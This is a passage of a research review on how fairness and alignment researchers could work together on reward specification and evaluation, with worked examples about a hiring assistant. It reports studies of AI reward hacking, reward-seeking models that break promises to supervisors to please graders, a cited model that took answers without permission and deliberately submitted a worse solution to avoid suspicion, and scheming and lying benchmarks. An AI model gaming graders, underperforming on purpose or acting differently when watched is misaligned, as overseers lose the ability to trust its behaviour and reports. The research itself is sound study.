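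Developers would use such a case to justify releasing a system, researchers to decide which experiments to run, and regulators to decide whether to believe the developer. Each group of researchers could also use the other's work in building it. Suppose the hiring company claims that its assistant treats applicants with career gaps fairly, and supports this with an audit using paired applications. The audit is good evidence only if the assistant behaves the same way when nobody is auditing it. A fairness researcher can design the pairs, while alignment researchers are familiar with the problem of checking whether an assistant recognises a test. The case needs both of them, which is what Thompson meant by reciprocal dependence.

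So far this is only a possibility. Most proposals for AI safety cases concern catastrophic harm, and there seems to be no documented case that combines work from the two communities. Researchers also know much less about advanced AI systems than engineers know about reactors, so a developer could produce a tidy argument supported by very little evidence. Such a safety case would help organise research but would be poor grounds for trusting the system.

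### The phrase "AI safety"

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that the phrase "AI safety" is a boundary object, because different communities can share a loose understanding of it without agreeing on a definition. In the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, safety included protection from discrimination. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, mainly addressed mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could therefore be safe by one document's standard and unsafe by the other's.

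Lawmakers, companies and campaigners use the phrase to find allies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under the same heading. Its specific instructions, rather than the word "safety", directed officials' work on each. An official dealing with discrimination needed nothing from one dealing with biological weapons. Wang also worries that the phrase conceals choices. For example, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may count as a safety measure even if they make catastrophe more likely by worsening the rivalry with China.

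"AI safety" is open to interpretation, but it meets little else of Star's standard. It has no common form that two groups fill in, and nobody moves between a shared version and a detailed one. It has not been very robust either. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and both the British and US institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The phrase is useful for bringing people together, but they still need something to work on.

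A shared reward model is probably a better candidate than any of these, because people have to agree on its training data before it can give a score.

### Is AI safety a trading zone?

Two pieces of work by sociologists, apparently from the same project, apply Galison's idea to AI safety. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, combines a study of technical experiments, a map of collaborations and an analysis of job advertisements. Its abstract describes AI safety as a trading zone between universities, companies, non-profits and governments. It treats the field's vague boundaries as productive rather than a sign of immaturity, and says researchers with mixed careers connect the field's academic and commercial parts.

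The network data come from *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by doctoral students in social science who collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% have more than one affiliation across the papers, but they make up a much larger share of the authors who most often lie on the shortest paths between others in the network. Institutions work with other types of institution almost as often as with their own type. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a lot but are less central than the leading universities.

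The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and commenters on the post doubted that 200 was enough. One pointed out that fellowship programmes pair students with mentors from elsewhere, which could make universities look more central than they are. Some of the apparent importance of mixed careers may also come from writing many papers, since an author with ten papers has more chances to list a second employer than an author with one, and also more co-authors.

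This may not be a trading zone. Co-authorship shows that people worked together, but not what they exchanged or whether they had trouble understanding each other. Collins and colleagues reserve the term for groups with a problem of translation and call any other exchange ordinary trade. An alignment researcher who moves from Berkeley to Anthropic gets more computing power and a higher salary, but may go on using the same terms and methods. Universities and companies differ in what they reward and what they keep secret, but on the available evidence they might be trading without needing a pidgin, or simplified shared language.

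Fairness and alignment research are in nearly the opposite position, with plenty to translate but little sign of regular exchange. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 59 papers as combining both fields, which suggests that some people have begun to use the two vocabularies together. A few of the researchers Roytburg and Miller found with work in both fields may be ambassadors or recruits, although it's impossible to tell from keywords whether they would pass an imitation game.

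A trading zone would also involve the same groups repeatedly exchanging things under rules they both recognise. IASEAI's conference could host this, but a conference mainly brings people together to talk. Fairness and alignment research therefore seem to have scattered trades but no established trading zone. A single laboratory where the two groups regularly exchange data and results would change that judgement, and a company may already have one but not have published how it works.

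### Explaining success after the fact

All of these concepts come from looking back at projects that worked. If physicists and engineers manage to build radar, a historian can find a pidgin, and if they fail, the historian can conclude that the pidgin never developed. The theory fits either outcome, so a team can't use it to decide what to do. The terms have also been applied very broadly. Galison (2013), in *Trading Plans*, welcomed their use in studies of city planning, including disputes over parking spaces in Naples.

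When the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel asked Galison what general principles govern translation between engineers and other groups, Galison replied that there may be no generic solution, according to Joho the Blog's *Berkman Lunch* (2007). *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a guide to Star's 2010 article, suggests that people also struggle to engineer boundary objects because they concentrate on the object and neglect the processes that produced it. For example, a team that copied Grinnell's forms could still lack collectors.

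The best reply is to design an object in advance and test it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI LEGO* for industry teams that want to find possible harms before they build an AI system. They first interviewed eight practitioners, who described technical plans that colleagues could not follow. In their software, a developer laid out the plan as blocks, one for each stage of development. Designers and product managers then went through the blocks using checklists and imaginary users generated by a language model, and marked the choices that might hurt someone.

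Wu and colleagues tried the software with 18 practitioners in six teams. The participants identified 195% more problematic design choices with it than with the baseline, which was a shared document and an existing guide to harms. The median likelihood rating of the harms was also 1.25 points higher on a four-point scale.

This shows that a planned object can change what a mixed team notices, which the historical cases cannot show. But sharing the object may not have caused the change, because the software also included better checklists and a language model that suggested people to worry about. Either might have lengthened the list for someone working alone. A longer list also doesn't necessarily make a system safer, and six teams is a small sample. The teams weren't made up of fairness and alignment researchers, either. Their members had different jobs, but nothing suggests that they saw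 each other's concerns as a distraction.

The theories also make some testable predictions. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* uses the radar laboratory to argue that large, unusual projects practically require a new shared language. This claim would be weaker if researchers found several such projects that succeeded without one. Collins and colleagues' scheme implies that buying a fairness audit as a deliverable will work only if the team can specify the audit beforehand. Researchers could test this by giving similar teams the same hiring assistant, having half of them order an audit and the other half bring the auditor into the team, and seeing which group found that the recruiters' instructions were at fault.

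## What would joint work on reward specification involve?

Developers who train an AI system with a reward model must decide whose judgements the reward model learns from and how hard to train the system against its scores. Fairness researchers have worked mostly on the first decision, and alignment researchers on what goes wrong when a system is trained too hard against the scores. Each problem can make the other worse, as a small calculation shows.

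### A majority, a minority and a penalty

The hiring example turned scores into predicted choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer that leads by d points has a 1 / (1 + e^−d) chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and E[r(a)] is the average score of π's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's answers have drifted from π₀'s, and β is the weight of the penalty for that drift. As in the hiring example, when β is small, a modest lead in score makes the model almost certain to choose the higher-scoring answer.

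Suppose raters compare two write-ups of an applicant with a career gap. Write-up x counts the gap against the applicant and y does not. Group A, the 70% of raters who have never had a gap, prefer x 90% of the time. Group B, the 30% who have had one, prefer x 20% of the time. If the developer pools the ratings, x wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% of comparisons, and the reward model scores x about 0.80 points higher than y.

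The table shows what happens if the assistant starts out writing x and y equally often. The last three columns give the chance that the assistant writes the one a rater prefers.

| | Assistant writes x | Group A | Group B | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 69% | 65% | 39% | 57% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.97% | 90% | 20% | 69% |

Group B loses 11 points from pooling with the tighter penalty and another 19 when the penalty is loosened. A developer who watched only the last column would see steady improvement despite these losses. If the developer had used only B's ratings, the assistant at β = 0.1 would write y almost every time, which would suit 80% of the group, so hard training isn't in itself harmful to B.

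A fairness researcher would recognise the pooling problem, and an alignment researcher would recognise over-optimisation, which is training so hard against an imperfect score that the result gets worse by the standard people care about. B's full loss occurs only when both problems are present, and most of the damage in this example comes from their interaction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about collaborations that split the work as "you handle fairness, we handle alignment" and never examine how the pieces interact.

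Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They compared a model trained on pooled ratings with one trained for a single group, and scored both by that group's own reward function. The pooled model falls short by at least a constant times ε(1 − η)/β², where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how unusual its preferences are, and β is the strength of the penalty. With everything else fixed, this minimum shortfall is larger for small or unusual groups and for weaker penalties. The constant depends on quantities that developers rarely know, so the theorem is more useful as a warning than for predicting the harm.

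### The 2023 review

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Davies and 30 colleagues, covers both problems in neighbouring subsections. It divides the method's difficulties into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require other methods or additional safeguards. It classifies pooling and reward hacking as fundamental.

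On pooling raters' judgments, they reported that raters agreed with one another or with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, and developers usually treat the disagreement as noise and go with the majority. They also classed the choice of raters as a tractable problem, though far from solved. OpenAI had reported that about half its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and Anthropic that 68% of the raters it hired were white.

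On reward hacking, they described a robot hand that people had trained by judging flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were grasping the object. They also cited evidence that language models trained without the drift penalty often learn to write nonsense that scores well, and that reward hacking becomes more likely as systems grow more capable.

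Most of the authors worked at universities, and others came from safety organisations such as Apollo Research. The review does not say which community each belonged to, so it can't show that fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers wrote it together. It does combine the two fields' literatures. One sentence on rater demographics notes that training can amplify the biases raters introduce, which is close to the problem in the table, but the review did not measure this amplification.

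### Who does the rating

Fairness researchers can bring methods for choosing raters and checking whom the choice serves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then typed an opening message, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where people were more likely to disagree.

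They then simulated letting different small groups of raters choose their favourite model, and calculated how well each choice would suit everyone else. In the American sample, models chosen by 100 men suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Models chosen by 100 white people appeared to suit the population better on average than the representative sample's choices, but they left non-white participants worse off, the same pattern as in the table above.

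The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others. Random choice would give 25%, so it was a clear favourite, but most people still preferred another model.

Kirk and colleagues chose among finished models rather than training a new one on each group's ratings, so the simulation doesn't test the effect of β. Their participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The project combined survey sampling and detailed demographics, familiar in fairness research, with the kind of ratings alignment researchers use to train reward models. Its 12 authors came from universities, companies and non-profits, and Oxford researchers led the data collection. Funders included Meta, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, the catastrophic-risk funder now called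 Coefficient Giving. The project therefore drew on both communities' methods and money, but the paper doesn't show that researchers from both worked on it together.

### Errors by group

Even with well-chosen raters, a reward model's overall accuracy can hide a failure. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, and varied how many came from each. They measured how often a single reward model picked the answer each group preferred.

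| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a two-to-one mix, the model was already slightly worse than a coin toss for the minority. A developer could easily miss this. If the test data had the same ten-to-one mix as the training data, overall accuracy would be 68.9%, just above the 68.6% for the even mix. The remedy is to report errors for each group separately, which fairness researchers call disaggregation. This takes little work, but the developer has to know who the raters were, and many preference datasets do not record this.

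### Training for the worst-off group

Disaggregation finds the problem without fixing it. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed fitting a separate reward model r_u for each group u and training for whichever group is doing worst:

max over π of [ min over u of E[r_u(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ].

The algorithm draws on the egalitarian rule in welfare economics, which judges a society by its worst-off members. If nobody has recorded which groups the raters belong to, it sorts them into clusters by how they choose. The work's funders included the National Science Foundation's programme on fairness in AI and US defence agencies.

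In the career-gap example, suppose "doing well" means getting the write-up one prefers. The max-min assistant then writes x and y equally often, so each group gets what it wants half the time, as it did before training. Compared with the assistant at β = 0.1, group B gains 30 points and group A loses 40, and the overall share of satisfied raters falls from 69% to 50%. Some people would consider that fair, and others would find it a strange result for an expensive training run.

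Using reward scores instead of satisfaction also requires somebody to choose a zero point before comparing the groups, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the gap between a group's two scores but not their level. The ratings don't determine which zero point is right. The assistant writes x 50% of the time if each group's scores average zero, and 39% of the time if each group's less-liked answer scores zero.

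There are compromises between max-min and a simple average. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min amounts to a weighted average with the least favourable weights, and offers a method that tries to avoid the practical limitations of both approaches. With scores that average zero, the weight on group B in the example would be 61%, although it supplies only 30% of the raters. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gini welfare function, which ranks the groups from worst off to best off and gives each one less weight than the one before it. The method steers an already trained agent, so a developer could change the weights without retraining it. Siddique, Li and colleagues built it for agents in settings such as resource allocation, where the separate rewards are visible, and not for language models.

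The experiments with max-min training are encouraging but small. In one, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A model trained on pooled ratings wrote positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min model's were positive and short. But a review can be both positive and short, whereas the assistant can't both count a career gap and ignore it. In the larger experiments, GPT-4 judged answers to 50 prompts. By the second group's standards, the max-min models beat the original model in 55.6% to 60% of comparisons, while models trained on a ten-to-one mix of the two groups beat it in about 45% to 46%. The max-min models seem to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so models trained on an even mix are a fairer comparison. The gain over those models was only two to eight percentage points.

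### Bias inside reward models

A reward model can also have unintended biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models that developers use or could use for scoring. In one test, each model scored two continuations of a sentence, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it.

Skywork-8B, a leading model, chose the stereotype 64% of the time for gender and 58% for profession, but only 43% for race and 40% for religion. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the model looked almost perfectly neutral overall, at 51%. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none preferred the opposite.

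Ghazaryan and Dönmez then compared these results with scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, for the 24 models that had them. Models with higher scores were much better at picking safe and ethical answers (rank correlation 0.80). They also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more (0.56 and 0.52), although most of this correlation came from differences between model families. The correlation for avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which was not statistically significant. A developer who picks the model with the highest RewardBench score therefore has little reason to expect less gender bias.

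Some bias tests can also reward the wrong thing. Of five models, InternLM2-7B was the best at avoiding stereotypes, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a sensible stereotypical one 56% of the time. If a developer used it as a judge, a language model might learn to avoid stereotypes by changing the subject, a danger an alignment researcher would recognise. But the result depends heavily on the task's wording. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the sentence, InternLM2-7B preferred the sensible sentence and lost its lead in avoiding stereotypes. They did not train any language model against these scores, so nobody knows how much of the bias would carry over.

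### Learning to please the grader

Alignment researchers can contribute tests of what a model learns from its reward. Reward hacking is visible in a model's behaviour, but a model might also behave well only because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts like one that does what they intend.

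Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task in which they could succeed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

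The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of capabilities training, without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change was the drop to 9% after it read that honesty was rewarded.

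In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to cheat on tests. Reversing the documents moved the original model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. Training a model to exploit one kind of test therefore seems to make it more responsive to graders in general.

These were not finished products, and the trend during o3's training was stronger on some tasks than on others. But Højmark and colleagues cite a similar case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

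Researchers could use the same method to check whether the hiring assistant treats applicants with career gaps fairly only when it expects an audit. They could give two copies of the assistant opposite sets of documents, one stating that the grader rewards equal treatment and the other that it rewards agreement with recruiters. If only the copy given the second set discriminated, a clean audit would be poor evidence of how the assistant treats real applicants. There is no published example of a team trying this.

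A team could also test the career-gap calculation by recruiting raters from both groups, training the assistant at several values of β, and measuring each group's outcome at every step. Chakraborty and colleagues' main experiments varied the mix of raters, while much research on over-optimisation varies how far training goes but treats the raters as one person. Varying both would show whether they interact as strongly in a real model as in the calculation.

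### A constitution by public vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented attempt to combine public participation with alignment training. Two of its seven authors worked at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and five had worked on it at Anthropic. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, reducing the need for human ratings. Anthropic's staff had written the usual list, but members of the public wrote the one used here.

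The team recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the recruiting company did not track. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, a website for online deliberation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive suggestions and rules they thought they could not train the chatbot to follow, leaving 275. They rejected a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. A chatbot in 2023 couldn't do that, but an AI agent with email access could, so the decision would be harder today.

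The software sorted voters into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement for each statement s:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2).

They called this group-aware consensus and, in effect, kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other liked a statement, it would score 0.475 and be excluded, however large the first group was.

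This rule handles the career-gap dispute differently from pooled ratings. Write-up x would score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and y would score 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the constitution would include neither. The minority can block a rule it opposes but doesn't get one in its favour, and the model has to deal with career gaps using whatever else it has learned.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". This is unfair to the formula, which gives a veto to groups that the software finds in the votes, but it is partly true of the result. With only two such groups, a small minority such as disabled people could be outvoted within both. Huang and colleagues could not check whether this happened because they chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

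They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people. The model trained on it was less biased in all nine categories of BBQ, a stereotype benchmark. The two models scored nearly the same in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%).

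The abstract also describes the models as equivalent in helpfulness and harmlessness, but the standard model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant. On the usual scale for such ratings, raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time, so the loss in harmlessness was small.

It is less clear why the bias fell. The public model more often declined to give opinions on political questions, and not taking sides could improve its score on BBQ, which includes questions that can't be answered from the given facts. Some of the difference could also be chance, because only one model was trained on each constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

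The two groups integrated their work. The votes determined the principles, which determined what the model was rewarded for, and the resulting model differed on a benchmark from bias research. Huang and colleagues presented the work at FAccT, although Anthropic is better known for catastrophic-risk research. But the non-profit specialises in public participation, and the experiment did not test for reward hacking or dangerous behaviour beyond asking raters to provoke harmful answers. It combined alignment methods with some aims of fairness research without needing a question about catastrophic risk.

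### What happened to public input

Anthropic's 2026 constitution came from a different process. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors, and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted 15 external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. The acknowledgements do not mention a public vote. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank answers.

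Anthropic has continued to ask people what they want, on a much larger scale. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company's societal impacts team says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses its research to change how Claude behaves.

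In 2023, however, anyone could trace a statement from the vote to the principle it became. The interviews reached 80 times as many people as the vote did, but the participants all used Claude already, and Anthropic decides what to do with their answers. The newer process may produce a better constitution, since 15 expert reviewers can think through conflicts between principles that a vote leaves unresolved, but it gives the public less control over the reward.

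### No rule satisfies everyone

Better methods can't remove every conflict over whose preferences to follow. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet three reasonable conditions in every case: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y; the collective order of x and y depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way.

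For example, suppose three equal groups rank three answers as x, y, z; as y, z, x; and as z, x, y. Two thirds of people prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent this cycle. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair has a clear winner.

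The career-gap dispute has only two options, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. The difficulty is simply that any write-up will disappoint somebody. Letting the assistant adapt to each user can help when people want different things for themselves, such as longer or shorter answers. It would not help here, because the recruiter's preference also affects the applicant.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that people only rank the options. Casper and colleagues note that simple comparisons lose information about strength of feeling, which matters if a career-gap rule mildly pleases 70% of people and makes the others lose their jobs. The sliders in PRISM record some of this information, and a developer could avoid the theorem's result by adding up the ratings. But somebody would then have to decide whether one person's 80 means the same as another's, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that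 such ratings are harder to compare between people than simple choices.

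## What would joint work on evaluation involve?

Someone has to check how a finished system behaves, whatever its developer rewarded in training. Researchers in both communities complain that common tests don't measure what people use them to measure. Fairness researchers have borrowed a method for addressing this problem from the social sciences, and it applies to tests for deception as well as bias.

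### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating AI systems is the same kind of task. They distinguish four things that AI researchers often conflate: a broad concept, a precise definition of it, an instrument for measuring it and the resulting score. The table applies these to the hiring assistant.

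| Level | For the hiring assistant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Treating applicants with career gaps fairly | People disagree about what fairness means |
| Precise definition | A gap makes no difference to how often the assistant recommends an interview | The definition ignores other harms, such as insulting reasons for a rejection |
| Instrument | 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the gap | All the invented gaps are for childcare and none for illness |
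| Score | The difference between the two interview rates | The difference is due to chance, or real applications look nothing like the invented ones |

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A team might define it by a list of patterns, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease, and have annotators count these in a model's output. A disabled person might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". A programmer might find that a bug leaves one of the patterns out of the total. It takes different people to notice problems with the definition and problems with the instrument.

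Far more people can argue about a written definition than can check a benchmark's code. Applicants with career gaps could dispute the definition in the table before anyone had written a test application. At the same stage, an alignment researcher could ask whether the definition covers an assistant that behaves well only during tests.

Researchers can also check a finished test in several ways. Its scores should agree with those from other good tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not simply follow scores for something else (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should converge if they all measure mathematical reasoning. The scores should also predict something outside the test, such as complaints from rejected applicants (predictive validity). Wallach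 and colleagues also consider the consequences of using a test. For example, an employer with a good fairness score might stop investigating complaints.

### From fairness research to AI in general

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) proposed this approach to fairness researchers, arguing that many of the harms the field studies come from a mismatch between a concept and the way a system measures it. For example, COMPAS, a program used in US courts, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrests depend on both where the police patrol and who commits crimes.

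The mismatch can be more mundane. Britain's benefits system measured a claimant's income over a rolling one-month period that did not always match when the claimant was paid. Someone paid £1,000 in wages on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, even though the system had recorded both payments correctly.

Jacobs and Wallach also argued that disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are often disputes about values. If one researcher wants the assistant to interview equal shares of two groups and another wants it to be equally accurate for both, more data won't settle their disagreement. The same is probably true of disputes over "safe" and "aligned", which people also use in several senses.

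By 2025, researchers were applying these ideas well beyond fairness. Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and colleagues from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face and several universities wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025). They draw three lessons from older industries: tests should reflect performance in real use, researchers should keep revising them, and somebody has to pay for institutions to run them. For example, car safety once meant preventing drivers' mistakes, but it later came to include how well a car protects the people inside it and, in Europe, pedestrians and cyclists.

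Weidinger and colleagues report that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system. Testing has also become expensive. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of processor time. A university fairness group could struggle to pay for this without a partner.

There is some evidence that one design method can serve both communities. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests by features such as the source of the inputs, the length of the interaction and the method of scoring. It applies the same list to a hypothetical fairness test and to three real tests about biological threats. This shows that the list fits both subjects, but not that a mixed team would design a better test with it.

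Writing precise definitions also takes a lot of work. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, built two AI tools to help. One drafts a definition directly, and the other uses several agents to follow the steps a person would take. A joint team could use such a draft to find its disagreements sooner, but would still have to settle them itself.

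### What benchmark designers leave out

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often designers of language-model benchmarks follow good measurement practice. They began with 46,114 conference papers, from which 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. The definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because these benchmarks measure things like "harmlessness".

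Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% relied partly on data that was easy to get, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

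These counts are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out most of the tests companies run privately.

A newer review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 210 safety benchmarks, defining safety broadly enough to include bias. It found that 81% use fixed questions to test only for risks the designers already knew about. In 79%, the main result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

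Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for each of two kinds of harmful content. If one kind makes up one request in 100 and the other one in 10,000, users will get the first kind once in every 2,000 requests and the second once in every 200,000, even though the refusal rates are the same.

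To estimate risk from exposure, someone also has to judge how bad each outcome is. Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers could probably agree on how to count requests. They would have much more trouble agreeing on how many discriminatory rejections are as bad as one set of usable instructions for a weapon. They can avoid that question by reporting a pass rate.

### The same fault in tests for bias and lying

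StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes. According to Wallach and colleagues, both go almost straight from a general description of a stereotype to a set of scored sentences. The crowdworkers who helped build the tests had to rely on their own understanding of "stereotype". They might have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one, so it is unclear what a model's score means.

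Developers have made the same mistake with honesty. A model can be wrong without lying, or lie when it knows the right answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that many supposed tests of honesty only check whether answers are correct, so a model that knows more facts appears more honest. As with the stereotype tests, nobody had defined honesty precisely enough to separate it from related concepts.

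MASK starts with a definition: a model lies if it states something that contradicts its own belief in order to make someone else believe it. The test then has three steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a reason to lie, for example by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a false figure.
2. Neutral questions on the same subject, asked several times, establish what the model believes. If its answers are inconsistent, the test records no belief.
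3. A second model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. A contradiction counts as a lie, whether or not the belief was true.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe current ones. MASK's definition of honesty is explicit, so critics can examine and dispute it. They could argue, for example, that a model that writes a misleading press statement on request may be following instructions rather than trying to deceive anyone.

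Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has similar problems. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into animals and lacked a strong theory, and they advise scheming researchers to avoid these errors. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that scheming experiments often look little like real use and can't show how common scheming is. It still describes the behaviour seen so far as a cause for concern.

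Fairness researchers could help here because they have debated for years what a test score represents. Alignment researchers could help with the problem that an AI system may recognise a test and change its behaviour to suit the grader, which earlier measurement theorists had less reason to consider.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

If a safety test mostly measures general ability, a developer can improve the score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such tests. They used 12 ordinary benchmarks to give each of 26 chat models a capability score, and checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

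| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (giving answers that people prefer) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, when the question contains the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the question leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, did not, and neither did most of the bias tests. In the stereotype benchmark BBQ, some questions track capability and others don't. When a question contains the answer, a model mainly needs to read carefully. BBQ includes these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind had reported the score on them as a safety result.

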